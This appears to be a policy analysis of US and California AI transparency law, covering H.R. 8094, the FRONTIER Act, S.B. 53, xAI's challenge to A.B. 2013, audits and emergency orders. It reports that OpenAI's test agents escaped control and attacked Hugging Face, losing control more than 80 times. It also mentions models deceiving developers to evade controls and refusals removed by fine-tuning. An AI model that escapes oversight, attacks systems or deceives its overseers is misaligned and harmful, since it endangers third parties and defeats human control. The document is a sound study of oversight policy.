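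*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that developers who had signed the EU's Code scored only marginally higher on documentation than those who hadn't. Signatories did better on information such as intended use and licensing, but nearly every developer documented training data, energy use and bias mitigation poorly. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. For a hospital choosing a model, a signature is therefore not a reliable sign of good documentation. Neither comparison measures the effect of the AI Act, because the Act also binds companies that haven't signed the Code.

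### Why a company might prefer the fine

California's A.B. 2013 has produced documents from the largest developers, but they are not very informative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* examined early summaries and found that Anthropic's was the most detailed, while OpenAI's and Google's were brief and vague. None was specific enough for an outsider to act on.

The same paper suggests that it may be rational for a company to publish too little and risk the transparency penalty, because describing its data precisely may give copyright owners or privacy regulators the evidence for a much more expensive case. At $2,500 per violation, the penalty is hardly a deterrent unless a court counts a very large number of violations.

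H.R. 8094's fines are larger but might not change companies' decisions about what to disclose. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. At $53,088 a day, the 2025 maximum for a continuing violation, a company could withhold one item for 77 years before its fines reached that sum. Most companies would want to avoid such long litigation with the FTC, and a court could order them to comply. The comparison still suggests that the FTC would get more information from a specific requirement than from a vague one, which a company could meet without revealing anything risky.

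### Safety promises that change

S.B. 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but they can rewrite those frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies. For eight of the revisions, the developer had also published an account of what it changed. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, such as a higher threshold for action or a weaker obligation. For 64% of these changes, the developer's account omitted the specific commitment or the direction of the change. The figure falls to 30% if a general reference to that type of commitment counts as disclosure.

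Excluding wholly new commitments, 75% of the material changes to the policies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's policy set a threshold for AI that accelerated research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

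The figures are approximate. AI models from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did most of the coding and all the independent checks. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. But when two other models recoded a sample, the share of unidentified changes fell only from 58% to 52–55%, and most of the changes were still weakenings.

Zhu also compared revisions before and after S.B. 53 took effect and found no fall in unidentified changes, which were at 60% before and 67% after. With three revisions in one group and five in the other, the comparison can't show that the law had no effect. The study also mainly traced companies' general safety policies, while some companies have written separate documents to comply with the law, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Zhu treated as a companion document. The legal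 duty to justify changes might therefore have affected documents that the main figures don't cover.

Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog that describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three, so only people who saved copies can check the changelog against them. A rule requiring developers to keep old versions online would cost them almost nothing.

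Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks all the edits, would also work. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its main policy, but not for the largest one. The FTC could adopt the same rule under H.R. 8094. The bill would let companies measure their models against specifications they write themselves, so without a record of changes, a company whose model broke a promise could quietly remove it from the specification.

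### Two rulebooks at OpenAI

OpenAI also has two safety documents. The older one, its Preparedness Framework, is voluntary. OpenAI published the other, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to meet S.B. 53's requirements, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In the newer document, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

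In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compared that promise with the system cards. It found no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra or two earlier releases, and accused OpenAI of breaking S.B. 53 at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that it had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how those practices matched legal requirements.

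OpenAI's answer doesn't fully address the complaint. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so results under it can't replace the missing tier. But OpenAI did publish extensive tests of hacking and weapons risks, so the dispute over those categories is more about the promised format than about whether it disclosed anything. A court would have to decide whether both kinds of omission violate the law.

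The episode shows that outsiders do use these disclosures, and that a published commitment makes a missing result easy to spot, since anyone could compare the two documents. Enforcement in this case depended on a small nonprofit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that it would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

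Comparing one company with another is harder, because OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's thresholds measure different things on different scales, and S.B. 53 lets each company choose its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general make rules. The state's Department of Technology instead advises the legislature on changes, so no agency can issue a common form on its own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

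Zhu left out system and model cards, where companies report most of their test results, so the study can't show how complete those reports are. Neither the study nor the Midas Project's complaint measured how much companies redact. H.R. 8094 would make redactions easier to count by requiring developers to mark and briefly justify each one.

### A cyberattack outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, for about two and a half days. The state said that the attack fell below S.B. 53's threshold for incident reports, although it should have been an ideal case for one, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both S.B. 53 and the earlier, vetoed S.B. 1047, said that Governor Newsom should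 have chosen S.B. 1047.

The law's definitions help explain the state's position. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can easily fall outside every category. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

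Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued the case by other means. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If Bonta succeeds, the case will support the argument that public safety statements are useful evidence even when nobody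 checks them at the time. It would be weaker evidence for disclosure laws, because companies also make such statements voluntarily.

The complaint also shows a limit of the debate over who can "easily modify" a model. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. If so, OpenAI itself made the dangerous version, and no outsider had to modify the model.

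According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta says the company otherwise answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The state learned the number of incidents through an investigation, not from a published report. H.R. 8094 might not have revealed it either, because the bill would require OpenAI to describe how it monitors and responds to incidents, but not to report how many occurred.

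## The arguments over compulsory disclosure

No committee has acted on H.R. 8094, so supporters and critics have argued about it mostly in interviews, press releases and letters. The most detailed argument against compulsory disclosure comes from a lawsuit over California's A.B. 2013, which requires summaries of training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block that law in December 2025.

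### Whether disclosure helps users decide what to trust

Beyer mainly argues that people can't judge when to rely on a model they know nothing about. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, he said that information about how a developer built a model would help users decide whether to trust it "for certain applications". Jacobs added that trust would decide the global AI race. Bloomberg Government cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever.

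The best reply comes from xAI's complaint, in which, according to the National Law Review, the company argues that people care far more about how well a product performs than about the datasets behind it. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a tax deduction wants to know whether the answer is right, and they can't learn that from a list of data sources. None of the eight items in H.R. 8094 would explain why a model gave a particular answer either, although Beyer was criticizing the lack of such explanations when he called these models a "black box".

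But users often can't see how well a model performs. A rejected loan applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the model treats similar applicants differently. The bank that chose the model could learn more from the test results that H.R. 8094 requires developers to disclose along with data sources. So xAI's objection is weaker against H.R. 8094 than against A.B. 2013. The trust argument holds fairly well for professional buyers like the bank, but much less well for individual users.

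xAI also argues that data summaries would help its competitors. Both claims can be true, because a rival's engineers may understand a description that means nothing to a customer. But if they can learn something from the summaries, so can experts who work for the public.

### What the bill's supporters want from it

Three organisations have endorsed H.R. 8094: the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the nonprofit Mental Health America. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety, privacy and safeguards. The sponsors' announcement names the other two groups without quoting them. Under the bill, performers would learn something about the sources of training data, and a mental health charity would learn what precautions models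 have for health questions and for children.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the bill would clarify and standardise what large developers already do. She objected to describing transparency as an extra burden. Akanksha Ray of Credo AI, a startup that helps businesses adopt AI responsibly, said that demand for transparency was strong. (Her company's customers would be among the main users of the disclosures.)

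Liz O'Bagy, AI policy lead at the industry group TechNet, told Bloomberg Government that the group's members support federal transparency rules that foster public trust and accelerate innovation. Her statement does not endorse H.R. 8094 itself. Developers have asked for one federal rule to replace several state ones, but the bill as written has no clause that displaces state law, so it would add federal requirements to the state ones.

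### What rights holders would learn

The sponsors say the bill would help artists and creators, who have "very limited insight into training data". A summary of that data would give them only a starting point for further investigation.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary under A.B. 2013 may give a dataset's name and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's California summary describes the data for all its systems together, in groups such as public material and data from partners, so it would probably tell an illustrator little she didn't already know.

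Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, has the opposite worry. He told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed designed to "create further avenues for litigation" more than to provide transparency, and that it ran counter to the White House's goals. Both sides can cite the White House framework, which advises Congress to avoid laws that hinder AI and also to strengthen protections for creators.

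Disclosure doesn't make lawful copying unlawful, but it can lead to expensive lawsuits that a developer would eventually win. Levine and the sponsors probably overestimate the effect of this bill, though, since the 2026 version no longer requires the information that copyright owners need to enforce their rights. A "sufficiently detailed summary" would help copyright owners much more if the FTC made developers name their datasets.

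### Making disclosure permanent and comparable

Companies can end voluntary disclosure whenever they like, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

A developer could reply that voluntary disclosure sometimes goes further than the law would. H.R. 8094, for example, wouldn't require the tests Anthropic runs on a model without safeguards, and a company that has met its legal duty may see less reason to publish anything else. That is a real risk, though customers and researchers could keep asking for more. The argument for compulsory disclosure is strongest for simple facts like training compute, because a company can easily stop publishing them and outsiders can't measure them accurately.

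A common format would make it easier to compare developers. The FRONTIER Act also requires machine-readable reports, though its purpose is to help people verify claims about models. But a format can't make different tests comparable. If one developer reports 92% on one medical exam and another reports 88% on a different one, a hospital still wouldn't know which model is better. H.R. 8094 accepts any "public or industry standard benchmarks", so the FTC would have to name particular tests to make the results comparable. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to do well on those tests.

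### The cost for small developers

Much of the cost of disclosure is the same for a large company as for a small one. If preparing the documents cost $150,000 a year in staff and lawyers' time (an invented figure), that would be 0.015% of revenue for a company earning $1 billion and 7.5% for a startup earning $2 million. A large company may even welcome a disclosure rule if its smaller rivals can barely afford to comply.

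Most small developers would fall below H.R. 8094's numerical thresholds, and the FTC would have to help the small businesses the bill covered. A.B. 2013, by contrast, has no size threshold.

The cost of disclosure also depends on whether the developer already has the information. A developer knows its model's release date and languages, and if it sells in Europe, it may already have filled in the EU's form on training data. Safety tests cost much more, especially for a small developer that needs them just to find out whether the modification criterion applies. That is a reason to accept cheaper tests from small developers, but a weak argument against requiring disclosure from OpenAI or Google.

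### Trade secrets

xAI says that A.B. 2013 would "gut the AI industry" and "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Its legal argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. A trade secret is a form of property, the argument goes, and it loses its value once competitors know it. A law that forces a company to publish the secret therefore takes the property without paying for it.

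Popular AI reports that xAI went further in its reply brief on appeal, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source. If a developer discovered that transcripts of repair manuals made its model much better at planning, naming them would let competitors copy the idea within weeks. But a broader description, such as "publicly available technical documents", would reveal very little.

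California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The trial judge also complained about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

CAIDP, an AI policy group, objects in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), that xAI claims trade secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. The objection is fair for the works themselves, but a selection can be a secret even when every item in it is public, just as a company's customer list is valuable even if all the customers are in the phone book.

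The two federal bills treat trade secrets differently, partly because they require different information:

| | H.R. 8094 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary of sources and a broad description | No disclosure required |
| Redaction to protect trade secrets | Not among the permitted reasons | Permitted |
| Redaction to protect safeguards | Only if necessary for security or public safety | Permitted for "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
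| What the regulator receives | Possibly a redacted filing | An unredacted copy |
| Keeping the redacted information | No rule | At least five years |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to disclose their data sources, so its exception isn't needed to keep those secret. A developer could use the exception to withhold how it assesses catastrophic risk, or part of the results, if it can justify calling them trade secrets, but the Commerce Department would still see the withheld material.

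Compared with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), lets companies withhold less from the public but more from the regulator. It does let the FTC decide that "sensitive" information should go only to the agency. The bill doesn't define "sensitive", and the FTC could use the term to cover genuine trade secrets. Congress could improve on both bills by combining H.R. 8094's short list of reasons for redaction with the FRONTIER Act's rule that the regulator gets the full text.

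### Publishing security-sensitive test results

Published test results can help attackers. If a developer reports that its filter misses 12% of dangerous requests, an attacker learns that repeated attempts may succeed. If the developer adds that most of the missed requests were written as fiction, the attacker also learns which kind of request to try first.

Both federal bills allow redactions for security and public safety. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay its public report on a model that it provides confidentially for security reasons, as long as Commerce gets the report on time. H.R. 8094 has no such delay, but some of the information could go only to the FTC. The agency would then hold information that hackers would want about weaknesses in the country's most capable models. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident and risk reports to officials with a specific need to know,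 and H.R. 8094 would benefit from a similar rule.

The security objection is strong against publishing methods but much weaker against publishing results. A company could report that outside testers removed the refusals for less than $500, which would warn a hospital or a legislator without teaching anyone how to do it. Secrecy also offers less protection when the weights are public, since an attacker can download the model and run the tests. A company might cite security to hide an embarrassing score. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could set standards for justifying redactions, whereas H.R. 8094 requires only a brief justification.

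### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a developer publish information about its model therefore regulates the developer's speech. The Supreme Court allows more regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising, than of political speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

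| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary | Uncertain |
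| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

A disclosure law might require a developer to state a fact about its product, such as "we trained this model on 33 trillion tokens," or an opinion, such as "this model is a danger to democracy." Most real disclosures fall between these, and it has become harder to predict where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, will draw the line between fact and opinion.

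In 2019, the court upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, because the warning didn't force anyone to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024, the court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it required companies to "opine" on that risk.

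Judges also disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. The Supreme Court has applied it only to laws against misleading advertising. Some judges would confine it to such laws, but other courts have applied it to cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from. If courts adopted the narrower view, many ordinary product disclosures would have to pass a harder test.

### xAI's challenge to A.B. 2013

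On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block A.B. 2013. He first decided that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech. He reasoned that the law gives people information they need to choose between xAI's model and others (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

xAI argued that the law really targeted its viewpoint, because the legislature's records described the law as a way to identify bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Bernal rejected this because the remark came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the statute asks about bias.

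Bernal was inclined to consider the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer* because the dispute had little to do with misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary. California won because xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed and hadn't done so, but Bernal warned that the company might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

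xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI reports. This is a difficult question for the state, because almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer. xAI (2026) had raised the same objection in a brief to the Supreme Court in March, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle". By 28 November the appeals court had not published a decision, so A.B. 2013 remains in force. The court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues.

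Several groups have filed briefs supporting California. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, adds that competition depends on the public knowing basic facts about AI products.

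Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. A ruling based only on trade secrets or on vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, expects the state to win. MacKenzie also thinks xAI is unlikely to win, but compares the case to an existential risk because a win would have such large consequences.

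xAI's vagueness argument would be harder to use against H.R. 8094. A.B. 2013 lists twelve topics and leaves companies to work out how much detail is enough, whereas the FTC would have to write rules before anyone had to comply with the federal bill.

### The climate ruling

On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case about two California climate laws, and the ruling is likely to influence xAI's appeal. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business and farming groups had sued to block both laws, as Stempel reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). The judges treated three kinds of disclosure differently.

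The court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These reports are factual and bear on investment decisions, so it treated them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The court left open whether *Zauderer* would apply.

The court found that California probably can't require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges reasoned that this information concerns other people's conduct, and that a company would have to collect it from outsiders or estimate it. They applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed.

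The court also found that the second law, which requires companies to report climate-related financial risk, is probably unconstitutional. They would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and explain how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority called some of the required content "subjective ideological assessments", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

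The ruling is preliminary and one of the three judges partly dissented, so a larger panel or the Supreme Court may still change it. For now, it is the best guide to how the Ninth Circuit would treat a law like H.R. 8094.

### The most vulnerable parts of H.R. 8094

| Required information | Closest comparison | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, languages, release date, knowledge cutoff | A company's own emissions | Low |
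| Sources and size of training data | A.B. 2013 | Fairly low, unless xAI wins |
| Efforts to follow a standard | No close match | Low, because developers may use their own specification |
| "Foreseen limitations or risks" | Climate-risk reports | Moderate |
| Precautions in twelve sensitive areas | Social media moderation reports | Moderate to high |

The requirement to describe "risks" is an obvious target because it calls for judgment about the future. A developer could argue that experts disagree about whether AI models make biological attacks more likely, as they did about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The government could answer that the requirement concerns the developer's own product, not a political question like climate policy. The word "foreseen" makes the requirement weaker as a safety measure but easier to defend in court, because the developer only has to report a view it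 already holds, whereas "foreseeable" might require it to form a new one.

The item on precautions may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. It covers questions about elections, law enforcement and national security, and a developer must decide which answers count as "harmful information" before it can describe its precautions. That resembles the social media law the court blocked in 2024. But the judges in that case suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The FTC could reduce the risk by asking developers what precautions they take and letting them define harm in their own words.

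A challenger like xAI would certainly also quote the announcement in which Beyer and the other sponsors presented H.R. 8094 as a way to find bias in models. Bernal could dismiss the remarks about bias in the A.B. 2013 case because no legislator had made them, but that reason wouldn't apply here. The government should still have the better argument, because the text of H.R. 8094 never mentions bias and looking for unfair loan decisions isn't the same as punishing a viewpoint.

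If Congress added a disclosure about modified models, much would depend on its wording. A requirement to predict what strangers will do with a developer's weights would resemble the rule on suppliers' emissions, because both concern other people's conduct. It would be much closer to reporting its own emissions if the developer had to report how its own model performed after fine-tuning, such as a 70% score on a virology test.

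Congress could also improve the bill's chances in court by collecting evidence. In the climate case, the court relied on studies showing that requiring companies to report their own emissions had reduced those emissions by about 7% to 8%. It rejected California's claim that companies were misleading the public, because the state hadn't proved it. H.R. 8094 has no findings, since the sponsors removed the ones in the 2023 bill. Hearings could at least record which buyers lack information and what they would do with it.

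### The objection that disclosure is too weak

The September letter to Senate leaders makes the opposite complaint and calls for binding government standards and independent evaluations of advanced models. It cites whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents involving AI agents. Its signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely all agree on technology policy.

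Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter six months after endorsing H.R. 8094. The two positions are compatible if disclosure is only a first step, but the bill wouldn't address one of the letter's main complaints, that companies hide cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. H.R. 8094 applies to models that a company provides to others, so unreleased models would mostly fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to send Commerce regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

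Defenders of a disclosure law can reply that the government can't enforce a standard until it knows how to measure compliance. Researchers still have no agreed procedure for testing whether a safeguard survives modification. If several developers published such tests, regulators could see which methods gave consistent results and how resistant safeguards could be made. This is a good argument for requiring those tests, but it does little to support H.R. 8094 as written, because the bill would let developers comply without running any.

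Disclosure also works only if someone reacts to it. If a developer reports that its model gives poor answers about drug interactions, hospitals have reason to choose another one, because they and their patients would suffer from the mistakes. If it reports that anyone can easily turn the model into a weapons adviser, most customers have little reason to leave, since the model still works just as well for them and the victims of an attack would probably be other people. Customer pressure can therefore do much to fix the healthcare and lending problems that Beyer described when he introduced the bill. It is much less likely to reduce the dangers behind the modification criterion, so the case for binding standards is strongest there.

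## Audits, corrective orders and the fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let outsiders check what developers publish and let the government suspend a dangerous model. It would also stop states from imposing similar duties. H.R. 8094 would do none of these things, so the public would rely mostly on the companies' own documents, and state laws would stay in force.

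### What each mechanism can check

The bill's duties increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. The table follows the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Mechanism | Who is subject to it | Question it can answer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | What does the developer claim? | $1 million a day |
| Published safety framework and yearly audit | Large frontier developers | Did the developer keep its promises? | $1 million a day |
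| Licensed verifier | Very large frontier developers | Were the promises good enough? | $1 million a day |
| Emergency order | Any frontier developer | Does the government have evidence of an imminent catastrophe? | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |

Suppose a developer reports that it fine-tuned a new model to remove its refusals and found no serious risk. The bill forbids the developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in the report or conveying a false impression, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This discourages lying, but a reader still can't tell whether the developer spent three months or one afternoon trying to make the model dangerous.

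Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year and provide access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditor could then check when the test took place, who ran it and on which version of the model. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

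The audit compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, so a developer that promises only an afternoon of testing can pass by doing that much. The Commerce Department could prevent this, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Audits would also help settle disputes like the one over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards, since an auditor could look for them in the company's internal records.

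Only verifiers, outside organisations licensed by Commerce, would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. They would report at least every six months. A verifier could repeat the fine-tuning test with a stronger attack, which Hossain and colleagues found can change the result completely.

The bill doesn't expressly require verifiers to test modified models. Each applicant for a verifier's licence proposes its own methods, and Commerce may license it only if every part of its plan is adequate. Commerce could therefore refuse applicants who planned to test only the model as released. This would be a practical way to get modified models tested without a new law, but it would cover only very large developers. For example, an open-weight developer that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $80 million would need an auditor but no verifier.

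Large developers must also register with Commerce, name their main owners and pay a fee. Registration differs from a licence because the bill gives Commerce no power to refuse it.

### How safe is safe enough

Verifiers would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Roughly, the condition is

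B > p × H

where B is the value of the benefits, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent an expected $2.5 billion in damage a year, but the definition wouldn't require the developer to install it because the model already passes.

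A duty of care usually requires precautions that are reasonable given their cost, so it would probably require that safeguard. The FRONTIER Act's definition is also more lenient toward the most useful models. Commerce could partly offset this through its minimum requirements for assessments, but a rule requiring every cheap and effective safeguard would be easier to defend if Congress wrote it into the definition.

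### Corrections and emergency orders

When a verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, and Commerce receives the opinion within 30 days of the original report.

The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the corrections. It requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the listed penalties are for violations such as failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or misrepresenting the facts. A company that was honest about its disagreement and refused to act might not violate any of the listed provisions. It would still have a damaging opinion on file with Commerce and would have to publish a redacted version of the assessment, which many companies would want to avoid.

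The stronger remedy is an emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could stop a company from running an unreleased model.

If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would expire by 15 April unless Commerce replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. No court could review the provisional order before a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered the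 evidence. A mistaken order would do the company serious harm, though waiting for a court could be worse if Commerce is right.

Commerce would have to publish each final order and its factual basis, with redactions, so the public might learn about a danger that the developer's report had left out. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

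The scope of the power depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the attack might be two years away. A developer would answer that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning. If a court agreed, the government would have no clear way to stop a model that a verifier had found inadequate but not immediately dangerous.

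The timing is a particular problem for open-weight models. A suspension can't recall downloaded copies, so the most important check is the one before release, but the bill doesn't require a verifier's approval then. A developer could publish a model's weights two months after one verifier's report and four months before the next. It would have to publish its own transparency report first, and Commerce could order an extra assessment if it knew about the release in time. A short amendment requiring a verifier's report before any first release of weights would fix this.

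### Whether the verifiers would be independent

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier might be lenient with a client to keep its business. The bill's main protection against this is that Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Verifiers must also disclose where their money comes from.

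Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. The bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some protection, few organisations would risk verifying a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But a verifier that was merely careless would face no liability for these claims, which seems too generous.

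The scheme also depends on an office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main criticism. The bill introduces the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, then makes that official responsible for writing the rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing incidents. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed one with room for new clients. If the office were slow or short of staff, the verifier requirement, the most demanding part of the law, might never take effect.

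Employees could fill some of the gaps. The June draft that preceded the bill protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act dropped those provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another essay on the bill, notes that members of the public could report safety incidents to Commerce confidentially. That channel is narrower than the one ARI wants because it excludes violations that are not incidents, such as a skipped audit. Employees who used it could also still lose their jobs.

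### What would happen to state law

Federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that directly conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law on a whole subject by forbidding states to regulate it. H.R. 8094 has no such clause, and a company could easily publish both the disclosures required by the FTC and California's training-data summary, so both laws would apply.

Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would instead have displaced state laws on model development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trahan's office confirmed the draft would override California's A.B. 2013.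 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.

A.B. 2013 is the only one of these four laws that expressly covers people who modify someone else's system, so losing it would have mattered especially for modified models.

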